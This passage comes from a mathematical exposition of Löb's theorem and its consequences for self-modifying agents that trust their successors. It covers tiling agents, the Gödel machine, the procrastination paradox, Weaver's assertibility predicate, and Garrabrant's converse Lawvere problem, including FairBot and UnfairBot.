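3. $T \vdash \Box\psi \to \Box(\Box\psi \to \varphi)$, from line 2 and the second condition.
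4. $T \vdash \Box\psi \to (\Box\Box\psi \to \Box\varphi)$, from line 3 and the second condition again.
5. $T \vdash \Box\psi \to \Box\Box\psi$, by the third condition.
6. $T \vdash \Box\psi \to \Box\varphi$, from lines 4 and 5.
7. $T \vdash \Box\psi \to \varphi$, from line 6 and the assumption $T \vdash \Box\varphi \to \varphi$.
8. $T \vdash \psi$, from lines 1 and 7.
9. $T \vdash \Box\psi$, from line 8 and the first condition.
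10. $T \vdash \varphi$, from lines 7 and 9.

The assumption enters only at line 7. Up to line 6, the argument holds for every sentence $\varphi$, true or false.

A theory $T$ is *sound* if everything it proves is true. The sentences $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$, one for each $\varphi$, express the soundness of $T$ in its own language. Even if $T$ is sound, by Löb's theorem it proves $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$ only when it also proves $\varphi$. When $\varphi$ is $0 = 1$, the sentence $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$ expresses the consistency of $T$. So if $T$ proves its own consistency, it also proves $0 = 1$. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

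### An agent that builds another agent

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* describes agents that approve similar successors and so repeat like tiles on a floor. Suppose an agent looks after a greenhouse, and let $W$ be its goal that the plants survive the winter. It takes an action $a$ only if it finds a proof in $T$ of $a \to W$, where $a$ also stands for the sentence "the agent takes action $a$". It considers handing the greenhouse to a successor with the same rule and theory.

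The agent must prove that $W$ will hold if it hands over control to the successor. It has the successor's program, so for any action $b$ it can prove that the successor takes $b$ only if $T$ proves $b \to W$:
$$T \vdash b \to \Box(b \to W).$$
The agent needs $b \to W$ itself, and the natural way to get it is to add the premise $\Box(b \to W) \to (b \to W)$, which means that if the successor proves $b \to W$, then $b \to W$ is true. By Löb's theorem, $T$ proves this premise only if it proves $b \to W$. The agent can therefore rely on the successor's judgement only about actions it has already checked itself.

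An agent would have little reason to build a successor if it had to examine the successor's possible actions one by one. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares consider successors far more intelligent than the agent reasoning about them. Demski and colleagues credit Yudkowsky and Herreshoff with the Vingean principle, which requires a result about tiling to allow for an agent that cannot predict what its successor will do. The agent's trust must then come from abstract facts about how the successor decides.

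The first agent can't rule out that its successor will take a given action, even when both agents can prove that the action would be ruinous. Let $e$ be the sentence "the successor opens the vents in a frost", and suppose $T$ proves that this would kill the plants, so $T \vdash e \to \neg W$. Then $e \to W$ is equivalent in $T$ to $\neg e$. If the successor opens the vents exactly when it finds a proof of $e \to W$, we get
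$$T \vdash e \leftrightarrow \Box\neg e, \quad \text{and so} \quad T \vdash \neg e \leftrightarrow \neg\Box\neg e.$$
The sentence $\neg e$ is therefore a Gödel sentence. If $T$ is consistent, the successor never opens the vents, but $T$ can't prove that it won't.

The blog post *A simple model of the Löbstacle* describes a chain of agents that all use the same theory and can each quit, continue or explode. Some search orders let an agent use Löb's theorem to prove that continuing is safe. This self-trust fails if an agent must consider exploding before it correctly reaches a conclusion about continuing, and the post concludes that such shortcuts are too fragile to rely on.

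Giving the successor a stronger theory doesn't help. If $T$ can prove that the successor's theory $T'$ contains every axiom of $T$, then $T$ also proves that every theorem of $T$ is a theorem of $T'$. A proof in $T$ that $T'$ is sound would then give a proof in $T$ that $T$ is sound. The Löbian obstacle therefore applies whenever the successor's theory is at least as strong as the agent's own, but a strictly stronger theory can prove the soundness of a weaker one.

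The agent can also avoid the obstacle by not delegating. *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine with an assistant that proves theorems in the same theory. When the assistant reports a proof of $A$, the machine learns $\Box A$ but cannot infer $A$. It has to retrieve the proof and check each line, although it already knows that every line will pass. Checking works for a single report, but the greenhouse agent would have to be present for each of its successor's decisions.

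### The Gödel machine

The state of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine contains the program that acts on the world, the program that searches for proofs, and the memory both use. The machine also stores axioms that describe its hardware, its initial program, what its designers know about the environment, and its utility, typically the expected total reward over the rest of its lifetime.

While one part of the machine acts, the proof searcher looks for a replacement program and a proof that starting this program now gives higher expected utility than leaving the machine as it is and continuing to search. When the searcher finds such a proof, the machine runs the replacement at once.

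Schmidhuber's optimality theorem states that each such rewrite is globally optimal, meaning that starting it is better than waiting for the searcher to find another. This follows almost directly from the condition for rewriting, because "continuing to search" includes every rewrite that the machine might find later. The theorem does not imply that the machine will ever find a rewrite, or that a rewritten machine is the best possible program. The theorem also requires the axioms to be sound and not just consistent, since a consistent theory can prove false statements, as Peano arithmetic does with the added axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent.

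Löb's theorem becomes relevant when the machine compares adopting a replacement with waiting. The value of each option depends on which rewrites a proof searcher will later approve, either the replacement's searcher or the present one. Any later rewrite will come with a proof that it is beneficial, but the machine can conclude that it will be beneficial only by assuming that the theory is sound, which the machine can't prove in general.

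The machine can justify some rewrites without that assumption. Suppose a replacement provably makes the same decisions as the present program but reaches each one sooner, and reaching a decision sooner never reduces the reward. The machine can then prove that the replacement is better without judging whether the decisions are good. But if the replacement searches for proofs differently or uses new axioms, it may make different decisions, and the machine needs some other reason to trust them.

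### Successors with weaker theories

The simplest solution is to drop the assumption that the successor's theory is as strong as the agent's. Let $T_0$ be Peano arithmetic, and let $T_{n+1}$ be $T_n$ plus, for every sentence $\varphi$, the axiom that if $T_n$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$. An agent that uses $T_3$ can make three handovers, to successors that use $T_2$, $T_1$ and $T_0$ in turn.

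| agent | theory | which of the four theories it can prove sound |
|---|---|---|
| first | $T_3$ | $T_2$, $T_1$, $T_0$ |
| second | $T_2$ | $T_1$, $T_0$ |
| third | $T_1$ | $T_0$ |
| fourth | $T_0$ | none |

The first agent can prove that whatever the second agent proves is true, so it can trust the second agent's judgement about the vents without predicting its decisions. The fourth agent can still look after the greenhouse, but it can't use this argument to justify handing over to another agent with the same theory.

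Each successor also accepts fewer proofs than its predecessor. For example, $T_1$ proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent and $T_0$ doesn't, so the third agent can take an action whose safety depends on this fact, but the fourth can't. Starting from $T_{1000}$ makes the chain longer, but it still ends. We can continue the list past the finite levels by labelling the levels with ordinals, the numbers that extend counting into the infinite, but every descending chain is finite because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

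### An endless descent and the procrastination paradox

We can also build a chain that descends forever even though every theory in it contains Peano arithmetic. Assume that ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is consistent, and let $c(n)$ state that no proof in ZFC with a code number up to $n$ ends in a contradiction. Peano arithmetic proves $c(n)$ for any particular $n$, since this requires checking only finitely many proofs. Let $S_n$ be Peano arithmetic together with the axiom
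$$c(n) \to (\Box_{n+1}\varphi \to \varphi)$$
for every $\varphi$, where $\Box_{n+1}$ means provability in $S_{n+1}$. The definition of each theory refers to the next, but Kleene's recursion theorem gives a single program that lists the axioms of all of them.

Since $S_n$ proves $c(n)$, it also proves $\Box_{n+1}\varphi \to \varphi$ for every $\varphi$. An agent with theory $S_0$ can therefore trust a successor with theory $S_1$, which can trust one with $S_2$, and so on without end.

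These theories are consistent. Suppose that ZFC is inconsistent and that its first contradiction has code $k$. For $n \ge k$, $c(n)$ is false, so the axioms added in $S_n$ are true. $S_{k-1}$ adds only that the theorems of $S_k$ are true, so its axioms are also true, and the same argument continues down to $S_0$. This argument can be formalized in ZFC, so ZFC proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, then every $S_n$ is consistent". If some $S_n$ were inconsistent, ZFC would prove that it is, because the derivation of a contradiction can be checked in ZFC. ZFC would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

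The drawback is that every $S_n$ proves the false statement that ZFC is inconsistent. Let $\lambda$ be the sentence "every $S_n$ proves that ZFC is inconsistent", and suppose Peano arithmetic proves $\lambda$. Then each $S_n$ proves that $S_{n+1}$ proves ZFC inconsistent. Within $S_n$, assume that ZFC is consistent. Then $c(n)$ holds, so what $S_{n+1}$ proves is true, and ZFC is inconsistent, which contradicts the assumption. So $S_n$ proves that ZFC is inconsistent. This shows that if Peano arithmetic proves $\lambda$, then $\lambda$ is true. Peano arithmetic can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves $\lambda$. Every agent in the endless chain therefore wrongly believes that the chain of trust will break at some later step.

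The false belief can affect what the agents do. In the procrastination paradox, the goal is for someone to press a button, no matter when. The agent in charge at time $t$ presses the button unless it can prove that a later agent will press it.

Suppose the agent at time $t$ uses $S_t$. It reasons that the next agent will either press the button or find a proof that someone presses it later. It also reasons that whatever the next agent proves is true, so in either case someone will press the button after time $t$. This argument is a proof of the required kind, so the agent waits. Every other agent finds the same proof, so no one ever presses the button.

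The argument does not depend on the details of $S_t$. If each agent's theory proves its successor's theory sound in this way, each agent proves that someone will press the button later, and this conclusion is false every time. Consistency is therefore not enough to make an endless chain of trust safe.

A weaker form of trust removes the false belief. Let the added axiom of $S_n$ state only that if $c(n)$ holds, then $S_{n+1}$ is consistent. By the same argument as before, each theory in the new chain is consistent, so the added axioms are true and the theories prove only true statements. If such an agent leaves the button alone because it has proved that someone will press it later, then someone will press it.

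If the first agent knows that the successor's theory is consistent, it can trust some of the successor's conclusions. Suppose the successor proves that the greenhouse never freezes, and that we can check by calculation whether it freezes at any given time. If the conclusion were false, Peano arithmetic could prove that the greenhouse freezes at some particular time, and the successor's theory would be inconsistent. The first agent can therefore trust a successor with goals of the form "this never happens". It can't in general trust a proof that something will happen eventually, such as someone pressing the button.

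### Weaver's justified assertion

Weaver keeps a single theory and changes what the agent concludes from a proof. Weaver also gives two cases in which an obvious repair for the machine with the assistant fails. The repair would let the machine act on $\Box A$ wherever it may act on $A$, so it could also act when it has a short proof that a proof of $A$ exists but the proof of $A$ itself is too long to write down.

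Suppose a machine may act if it proves that $A(n)$ holds for every number $n$. It has proved that for every $n$ it can prove $A(n)$, but it can't conclude from this that $A(n)$ holds for every $n$. For example, let $A(n)$ be "$n$ is not the code of a proof of $0 = 1$". The machine can prove that each of these sentences is provable. If $n$ is not such a code, a calculation proves $A(n)$. If it is, the machine's theory is inconsistent and proves everything, including $A(n)$. If the machine could then conclude that $A(n)$ holds for every $n$, it would have proved its own consistency.

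In the other case, the machine proves "$A$, or $A$ is provable". Either alternative would entitle it to act, but it can't determine which holds. Deleting every reference to provability would not be safe either, because Peano arithmetic proves "if my consistency is provable, then $0 = 1$ is provable", which the deletion would turn into "if I am consistent, then $0 = 1$".

Weaver therefore adds a predicate $J$ for *assertibility*, where $J\varphi$ means that there is a perfect rational justification for asserting $\varphi$. His axioms include $\varphi \to J\varphi$ and rules that let $J$ pass through "and", "or", "for every" and "if". He omits the converse, $J\varphi \to \varphi$, since accepting it would mean accepting all justifications at once, including any that already relied on the converse. For sentences that contain $J$, he also gives up the law of excluded middle, the principle that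 every sentence is either true or false.

The flip map shows why both omissions matter. Let $L$ be a sentence equivalent to "not $JL$". If $L$ holds, then $JL$ holds by the first axiom, but so does "not $JL$", so $L$ is false. It follows that $JL$ cannot be false. With excluded middle, we could conclude $JL$, and the theory would then prove that $0 = 1$ is assertible. With the converse axiom, $JL$ would imply $L$. Since $L$ is false, we would get "not $JL$", which is equivalent to $L$, and the theory would be inconsistent.

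With one more axiom, stating that the theory's main axioms are assertible, the theory proves that everything it can prove is assertible and that its own consistency is assertible. When the assistant reports a proof of $A$, the machine can conclude $JA$, and its designers can allow it to act on that. Weaver also proves that this is safe when $A$ is a statement of arithmetic. If the original theory of arithmetic is sound and $A$ is false, the extended theory proves none of $A$, $JA$, $JJA$, and so on.

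The agent still cannot trust a successor with exactly the same rule for acting. Löb's theorem applies to the extended theory too, so for any sentence $C$, the theory proves "if $C$ is provable in this theory, then $C$" only if it proves $C$. Suppose the successor acts on a proof that its action will make $W$ hold. The first agent can then prove $JW$. If it acts on that proof, its own predecessor can prove only $JJW$, and so on. An agent that accepts up to ten $J$s can trust a successor that accepts up to nine. This approach therefore keeps the theory's strength constant, but each successor in a chain must accept fewer $J$s than the agent before it.

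### Dropping a provability condition

We can also avoid Löb's theorem by weakening the rules for $\Box$ on which its proof depends. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, considers logics in which $\Box$ means "the agent knows" or "the agent believes". He lists the three provability conditions and adds a fourth, that the sentence $\psi$ from line 1 exists. For an agent, the third condition is called positive introspection, which means that if the agent believes something, it believes that it believes it.

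He then shows that several standard logics satisfy the three conditions. One is S5, the most widely used logic of knowledge, which includes the *truth axiom* that whatever an agent knows is true. If we add the sentence $\psi$ for every $\varphi$, the assumption of Löb's theorem holds for every sentence, so the agent knows everything, including contradictions. KD45, the standard logic of belief, assumes that an agent never believes a contradiction, but with the same sentences added, Löb's theorem implies that the agent does believe one.

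Ahrenbach argues that these logics cannot avoid the problem by excluding self-reference, because game theorists already use self-referential sentences in them. For example, a fact is common knowledge when everyone knows both the fact and that it is common knowledge. This kind of self-reference is harmless, and S5 with common knowledge is consistent, because the definition does not negate the sentence it defines. In contrast, $\psi$ appears in the "if" part of its own definition, which has the effect of a negation. Abramsky and Zvesper were likewise able to keep self-reference in their models of two players by removing negation.

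For agents that can form $\psi$, Ahrenbach concludes that one of the troublesome axioms must be dropped, and he proposes two weaker logics. He is not prepared to defend giving up the truth axiom, so positive introspection seems the natural candidate. Dropping it invalidates line 5 of the proof of Löb's theorem, but a shorter argument reaches a contradiction without it. Let $K$ stand for knowledge, and let $L$ be equivalent to "not $KL$". By the truth axiom, $KL$ implies $L$, and $L$ implies "not $KL$", so $KL$ is false and $L$ is true. Since this proves $L$, the agent knows $L$ by the first provability condition, which contradicts the falsity of $KL$. A logic of knowledge that keeps the truth axiom must therefore also restrict the first condition or the sentences that an agent can form.

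Belief does not require the truth axiom, but the greenhouse agent needs something close to it. It has to believe, for every $\varphi$, that if it believes $\varphi$ then $\varphi$ is true. Write $B$ for belief, and let $L$ now be equivalent to "not $BL$". Then $BL \to L$ is equivalent to $L$, so an agent that believes $BL \to L$ also believes $L$. This proves $BL$, and therefore "not $L$". By the first condition, the agent believes "not $L$" as well, so its beliefs are contradictory. This argument doesn't use positive introspection either. Dropping that condition can keep Löb's theorem from applying to an agent's beliefs, but it does not let the agent trust all of them.

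### Agents that do not act on proofs

All of this assumes that an agent acts only when it has a proof, and most systems that learn from data don't work that way. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) wants AI systems to learn human values statistically. Proving that such a system is ethical is difficult, so he proposes estimating the probability that it fails and making that probability small. If an agent needs only a high probability that its successor will behave well, it is not obvious why Löb's theorem should matter.

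The second provability condition can fail for an agent that counts a sentence as believed if its probability is at least 0.99. The agent may believe $\varphi$ and $\varphi \to \psi$ without believing $\psi$, whose probability may be only 0.98, so lines 3 and 4 of the proof of Löb's theorem no longer follow. If the agent requires probability 1, the second condition holds again, and an agent that also satisfies the other two conditions faces the same obstacle. The obstacle therefore concerns a demand for certainty about one's own reasoning, whether that certainty comes from proofs or from probabilities.

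If an agent accepts less than certainty about each successor, the risk of a fault accumulates over a long chain. If each successor has an independent 1% chance of being faulty, the probability that a hundred successors are all sound is about 37%. To reach 99% for the whole chain, the chance of a fault at each step has to be about one in ten thousand. Someone who wants an agent to modify itself many times without supervision therefore needs very reliable estimates, which is a reason to be interested in proofs even if the agent learns statistically.

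Hibbard also argues that definitions of AI restricted to finite sets are adequate for a finite universe and avoid the mathematical problems of infinite sets. In a finite model, an agent can in principle check every case, so it does not need to trust a general theory. But a successor with only 300 bits of memory has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe, so in practice the agent would still have to rely on abstract reasoning. A version of Löb's theorem also holds for proofs of limited length.

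In the tiling results of Demski and colleagues, an agent trusts another, possibly its own later self, if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. Their agents follow *updateless decision theory*, which recommends the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before making its observations. In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its whole policy in advance. If utility depends only on how the agent behaves, any policy that involves self-modification is worth exactly as much as one that produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because an agent that decides everything at once never has to trust a later decision.

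In another version, the agent chooses its response to each observation separately, so its choices can be poorly coordinated. In one example, an agent chooses between a green and a red button twice, and forgets the first choice before it makes the second. It receives $10 if it chooses green both times, $5 if it chooses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to choose red the other time, it will choose red this time too, although choosing green both times would earn it more. An agent with this problem has a reason to modify itself, so the tiling theorems for this version must assume that the problem does not arise.

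The most realistic of these theorems satisfies the Vingean principle, since the agent knows only that its later choices will follow the same decision rule. But the theorem also requires that the agent value its later choice at least as highly as it would if it already knew which action was best. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and they call the assumption almost a violation of the principle. The theorem also allows only modifications that replace the response to one observation with a fixed action. This excludes the flip map, which reverses the current answer and therefore depends on it.

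These agents avoid Löb's theorem, but the results do not explain their trust in a successor, because much of that trust is assumed. This supports part of the reply to Hibbard, namely that an agent that learns statistically still needs some reason to expect good decisions from a successor it cannot predict. It does not show that the reason must be a soundness proof.

How much trust an agent needs also depends on which of its parts can change. A reader who commented on *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for help with research on tiling agents, suggested studying systems whose learning algorithm has a fixed top level, while everything below it may become very powerful. If the greenhouse agent can replace its plans and weather models but not the checker that approves them, the checker never has to prove that another checker is sound. The agent's designers still have to decide whether to trust the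 checker, but only once, before they switch the agent on.

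## Agents that act with probabilities: can one space of agents contain every policy?

Agents that reason with probabilities can avoid Löb's theorem by accepting less than certainty. If they also act with probabilities, they avoid the contradiction that ruled out a perfect predictor. Suppose the contrary agent answers yes with probability 1 − p when the predicted probability of yes is p. The prediction 1/2 is then correct, because the flip map, which sends p to 1 − p, leaves 1/2 unchanged.

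If an agent's probability of saying yes depends continuously on the probability predicted for it, then some prediction is correct, by Brouwer's theorem. No prediction is correct for an agent that switches from a certain yes to a certain no when the predicted probability reaches 1/2. So the usual diagonal argument rules out a collection of agents that has every possible policy towards its own members, but it doesn't rule out a collection that has every *continuous* policy.

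### Garrabrant's open problem

In *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory*, an agent observes one other agent and then takes one of two actions. For each agent it might observe, its policy gives the probability of taking the first action. The agents form a *topological space* $X$, a set with enough structure to determine which maps are continuous. Garrabrant asks whether some $X$ has a continuous surjection onto $[0,1]^X$, the space of continuous maps from $X$ to $[0,1]$.

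We can also state the problem as a table in which the entry $E(a, x)$, in row $a$ and column $x$, is the probability that agent $a$ takes the first action when it observes agent $x$. We want $E$ to be a continuous map from $X \times X$ to $[0,1]$ and every continuous policy $g$ to be a row of the table, meaning that some agent $a$ has $E(a, x) = g(x)$ for all $x$.

Garrabrant wants a surjection so that the space includes an agent for every continuous policy. He wants continuity so that a small change in an agent makes only a small change in its policy. Other agents can then respond continuously to an agent by responding continuously to its policy.

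A solution would also give a new proof of the one-dimensional case of Brouwer's theorem. For any continuous map $t$ from $[0,1]$ to itself, the modified diagonal $t(E(x, x))$ is a continuous policy, so some agent has this policy, and Lawvere's argument gives a fixed point of $t$. The blog Mathematics and Computation (2007) had already suggested this route and raised the question of whether the real line has a continuous surjection onto the continuous maps from the line to $[0,1]$.

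A commenter on Garrabrant's post objects that continuity already rules out perfect play in Matching Pennies. Two players each show heads or tails, and the player called the matcher wins if the coins match. If the matcher observes that its opponent shows heads with probability $p$, its best response is heads when $p > 1/2$ and tails when $p < 1/2$. If $X$ contains opponents whose $p$ varies continuously through 1/2, this response is discontinuous, so no agent in $X$ has it.

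The objection is correct, but the loss can be very small. Suppose the players bet a dollar, and the matcher's probability of heads rises steadily from 0 at $p = 0.49$ to 1 at $p = 0.51$. Its expected winnings are at most half a cent below those of the best response. A steeper rise reduces the loss, but never to zero. A solution to Garrabrant's problem would therefore contain players of Matching Pennies whose expected winnings are arbitrarily close to those of the best response, but none that always equals them.

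### FairBot and UnfairBot

In *The Ubiquitous Converse Lawvere Problem*, Garrabrant (2017) asks for a stronger property and motivates it with a prisoner's dilemma between agents that can read each other's code. Let $E(A, B)$ now be the probability that $A$ cooperates with $B$. The utility of $A$ is
$$2E(B, A) - E(A, B),$$
so each agent gains 2 if the other cooperates and loses 1 if it cooperates itself.

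Garrabrant wants a FairBot, an agent that cooperates with each opponent exactly as often as that opponent cooperates with it. A surjection doesn't clearly provide one. For any fixed agent $A$, "cooperate with $B$ as often as $B$ cooperates with $A$" is a continuous policy, so by surjectivity some agent $A'$ follows it. But $A'$ matches how often $B$ cooperates with $A$, which may differ from how often $B$ cooperates with $A'$.

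To make $A'$ and $A$ the same agent, Garrabrant assumes that the interpreter is *ubiquitous*. A continuous map $F$ from $X$ to $Y$ is ubiquitous if for every continuous map $G$ from $X$ to $Y$ there is a point $x$ with $F(x) = G(x)$. The stronger problem is to find a space $X$ with a ubiquitous map to $[0,1]^X$. Such a map is also surjective, since $G$ can be constant.

Let $G$ send each agent $B$ to the policy "cooperate with each opponent as often as that opponent cooperates with $B$". If the interpreter is ubiquitous, there is an agent, FairBot, whose policy is the one that $G$ assigns to it. The same argument gives an UnfairBot, which cooperates with probability $1 - p$ when its opponent's probability of cooperating with it is $p$.

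Let $p$ be the probability that FairBot cooperates with UnfairBot, and $q$ the probability that UnfairBot cooperates with FairBot. FairBot's policy requires $p = q$, and UnfairBot's requires $q = 1 - p$. The only solution is $p = q = 1/2$. If the agents could only cooperate or defect with certainty, there would be no solution, so no collection of such agents could contain both.

Against FairBot, an opponent that cooperates with probability $p$ has utility $2p - p = p$, so it does best by always cooperating. Two FairBots must cooperate with the same probability, but any probability satisfies this condition, including 0. They may therefore always defect against each other, and ubiquity doesn't rule this out.

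The ubiquitous version also gives a stronger result about self-modification. Let $m$ be a continuous self-modification, which sends each agent in $X$ to its replacement. If the interpreter $F$ is ubiquitous, taking $G(x) = F(m(x))$ gives an agent $x$ with the same policy as its replacement $m(x)$. This is the counterpart of Kleene's recursion theorem. A surjection by itself gives fixed points only for maps of probabilities.

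### Tests that a solution has to pass

Even when the diagonal argument gives no contradiction, a solution may not exist. Trimble gives an example in *Cantor's theorem for posets*. The values are 0 and 1 with $0 \le 1$, the codes form an ordered set $Y$, and only order-preserving maps count. Among the maps from $\{0, 1\}$ to itself, this excludes only the flip map, as in the first stage of Scott's construction, so every remaining map has a fixed point. But Trimble proves that no $Y$ has an order-preserving surjection onto the order-preserving maps from $Y$ to $\{0, 1\}$.

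The case where $Y$ is the set of whole numbers shows why. An order-preserving policy outputs no for every agent, or yes for every agent from some number onwards, so there are no more policies than agents. But if agent $k$ outputs yes for every agent, so must every later agent, because the interpreter preserves order. Only the finitely many agents before $k$ can have other policies, and there are infinitely many of those, so some policies belong to no agent.

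One quick test of a proposed construction for Garrabrant's problem is to replace the interval with a circle. No space $X$ has a continuous surjection onto the continuous maps from $X$ to the circle, because a quarter turn of the circle has no fixed point. Any construction that would work equally well for the circle must therefore contain a mistake.

Garrabrant first asked for a *homeomorphism* between $X$ and $[0,1]^X$, a continuous one-to-one correspondence whose inverse is also continuous. Sam Eisenstat proved that this is impossible. The inverse would continuously assign a code to each policy. Lawvere's proof would then give a rule that selects a fixed point of every continuous map $t$ from $[0,1]$ to itself, with the selected point depending continuously on $t$.

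An example shows that no such rule exists. Let $t$ send each $p$ to the nearest point of $[1/3, 2/3]$, so that $t$ fixes every point of that interval. Adding $\varepsilon > 0$ to all values of $t$ leaves $2/3 + \varepsilon$ as the only fixed point, while subtracting $\varepsilon$ leaves only $1/3 - \varepsilon$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks to 0, the selected point would have to approach both 2/3 and 1/3.

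The argument rules out any surjection with a continuous rule for finding codes. So in a solution to Garrabrant's problem, an agent that selects its successor by describing the policy it wants must sometimes switch to a distant successor when the description changes only slightly.

Every continuous map from one of Scott's reflexive domains to itself has a code. A comment on Garrabrant's post shows that a space with this property would solve the problem if it also contained a copy of $[0,1]$ and had a continuous map onto the copy that left each of the copy's points in place. No domain has such a map, because every continuous map from a domain to $[0,1]$ is constant. If $y$ contains all the information in $x$, every open set that contains $x$ also contains $y$, so a continuous map to $[0,1]$ must give them the same value. Every member of a domain contains all the information in $\bot$, so the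 map must give every member the same value as $\bot$. An agent that has to give a definite probability before it has any information can therefore never change that probability.

### Codes made of bits

Most agents are stored as bits, which rules out a solution of Garrabrant's kind. Suppose each agent is an infinite string of bits, and two strings are close if they agree on a long initial stretch. Let $d(x) = E(x, x)$ be the diagonal. Since the space of strings is compact, there is an $n$ such that the first $n$ bits of $x$ determine $d(x)$ to within less than 1/3.

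A contrary policy $q$ can be defined using only those $n$ bits: $q = 1$ if some string that starts with them has $d \le 1/3$, and $q = 0$ otherwise. The diagonal $d$ is below 2/3 where $q = 1$ and above 1/3 where $q = 0$, so $q$ never equals $d$. The policy $q$ is continuous because it depends on finitely many bits, but no agent $c$ can have it, since then $d(c) = E(c, c) = q(c)$.

The policy $q$ jumps between 0 and 1 but is still continuous, because it jumps only across gaps between the codes. Randomising therefore removes the contradiction only if the space of agents, and not just the space of probabilities, has too few gaps to allow such a jump. Representing agents as finite files doesn't meet this condition, because each finite text is isolated from the others, which makes every policy on such texts continuous.

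### Distance and steepness

Spaces without gaps can fail for another reason. In a comment on Garrabrant's post, David Simmons considered spaces with a distance between agents and replaced continuity with *uniform continuity*. A policy is uniformly continuous if, for any desired accuracy in the agent's own probability, the same precision in observing the opponent is enough for every opponent. Simmons proved that no uniformly continuous table contains every uniformly continuous policy, because one can always construct a policy that needs more precision than the table provides.

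A version of this idea rules out many spaces in Garrabrant's original problem. Suppose $X$ is a metric space and a union of countably many compact sets $K_1, K_2, \ldots$. The real line is an example, since it is the union of the segments $[-n, n]$.

1. If every point of $X$ is isolated, every policy is continuous, and the jumping map from the start of this section gives a policy with no code. Otherwise, $X$ contains a sequence of distinct points $y_1, y_2, \ldots$ that converges to another point $y$.
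2. Let $m_n(i)$ be the largest difference between $E(a, y_i)$ and $E(a, y)$ for any agent $a$ in $K_n$. Because $K_n$ is compact and $E$ is continuous, $m_n(i)$ approaches 0 as $i$ grows.
3. For each $n$, choose a number $i_n$, larger than the one before, with $m_n(i_n) < 1/n$.
4. Let $g(y) = 0$ and $g(y_{i_n}) = 1/n$, and let $g$ be 0 at the other points of the sequence. By a standard theorem of Tietze, we can extend $g$ to a continuous policy on all of $X$.
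5. Between $y$ and $y_{i_n}$, the policy $g$ changes by $1/n$, but the policy of every agent in $K_n$ changes by less. So no agent in any piece has policy $g$.

This is another diagonal argument, but it produces a policy that is too steep for any agent, whereas the earlier ones produced a policy that contradicts every agent. It covers the line, so the answer to the question from 2007 is no. It also covers spheres and other *manifolds* (spaces that look like ordinary Euclidean space near each point), as well as unions of countably many manifolds inside a larger space with a distance.

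Simmons also estimated what a more modest goal would require. Suppose again that agents are bit strings, and that we want to include every yes-or-no policy that depends only on the first $n$ bits of the opponent. There are $2^{2^n}$ such policies, so the interpreter has to read at least $2^n$ bits of the agent's own string to tell them apart. This is 1,024 bits for $n = 10$, but about $10^{30}$ for $n = 100$. So even when a space contains every policy of some limited kind, its agents may be impossible to run.

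### McCallum's preprint

The preprint *Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem as a Corollary of Lawvere* (McCallum, 2020) claims that the problem has no solution, as long as $[0,1]^X$ has a suitable topology. McCallum had earlier announced a positive solution in a comment on Garrabrant's post, but withdrew it after Alex Mennen pointed out a flaw.

The impossibility proof has a gap. It uses a collection $S$ of sets of whole numbers that is closed under computation, so anything a program can compute from a member of $S$ is also in $S$. McCallum takes a continuous map $t$ of $[0,1]$ that has a description in $S$ but no fixed point with a description in $S$. Lawvere's proof would construct such a fixed point, a contradiction.

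No such map $t$ exists, because a program can find a fixed point by repeated halving. If $t$ fixes a rational number, that number is in $S$. Otherwise $t(0) > 0$ and $t(1) < 1$, and the program can calculate $t(1/2)$ precisely enough to tell whether it is above or below 1/2. If it is above, the program keeps the right half of the interval, and if below, the left half. It then repeats the process on the new interval. The intervals shrink to a fixed point, which is in $S$ because the program computes it from $t$. McCallum relies on a logical result that holds for a square, where a computable continuous map can lack a computable fixed point, but not for the interval. This proof therefore doesn't establish that Garrabrant's problem has no solution, though the claim may still be true.

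McCallum also gives a positive variant in which the same set of agents has two topologies. The agents are bit strings whose length is the first uncountable ordinal, longer than any ordinary infinite sequence. The first topology applies when others observe an agent, and it measures closeness by agreement at finitely many places. The second applies when we ask whether an agent's policy changes continuously with the agent, and it is more demanding because closeness means agreement on an initial stretch of any countable length.

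With this second topology, it is easy to find a continuous surjection onto the policies. There are only as many continuous policies as ordinary infinite bit sequences, so the start of each agent's string can encode its policy. The same construction would work for the circle, so by Garrabrant's test the surjection alone can't prove Brouwer's theorem. McCallum therefore adds a condition, which Higuchi also emphasises, that implies the diagonal is continuous in the topology that observers use.

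The contrary policy for bit strings shows that this condition can't hold. The space is compact in the observers' topology, so finitely many bits determine the diagonal to within less than 1/3. Let $q$ be a policy that depends only on those bits and differs from the diagonal everywhere. Then $q$ is continuous, so it would need a code, but at that code it would have to equal the diagonal, which is a contradiction. The positive variant is therefore false for $[0,1]$.

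McCallum's paper is still a preprint, with no known refereed version or published rebuttal. Higuchi's 2026 survey describes its results without checking their proofs. Both versions of Garrabrant's problem therefore appear to be still open. Eisenstat (2017), in *Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem*, left them open but answered the problem "in spirit" by replacing continuous policies with those that agents can compute using a reflective oracle.

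### A universe with countably many real numbers

We can also change the problem by posing it in different mathematics. A *topos* is a category with enough structure to serve as a mathematical universe, with its own sets, functions and logic. *The Countable Reals* (Bauer and Hanson, 2026) constructs a topos in which there is a surjection from the whole numbers onto the real numbers, and another onto the infinite sequences of numbers in $[0,1]$.

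Such a sequence is a map from the whole numbers to $[0,1]$, so the second surjection satisfies the hypothesis of Lawvere's theorem. If each whole number represents an agent and a policy assigns a probability to every agent, then every policy in the topos belongs to some agent. Lawvere's theorem then implies that every map in the topos from $[0,1]$ to itself has a fixed point. Bauer and Hanson derive Brouwer's theorem in the topos for cubes of every finite dimension and for an infinite-dimensional cube.

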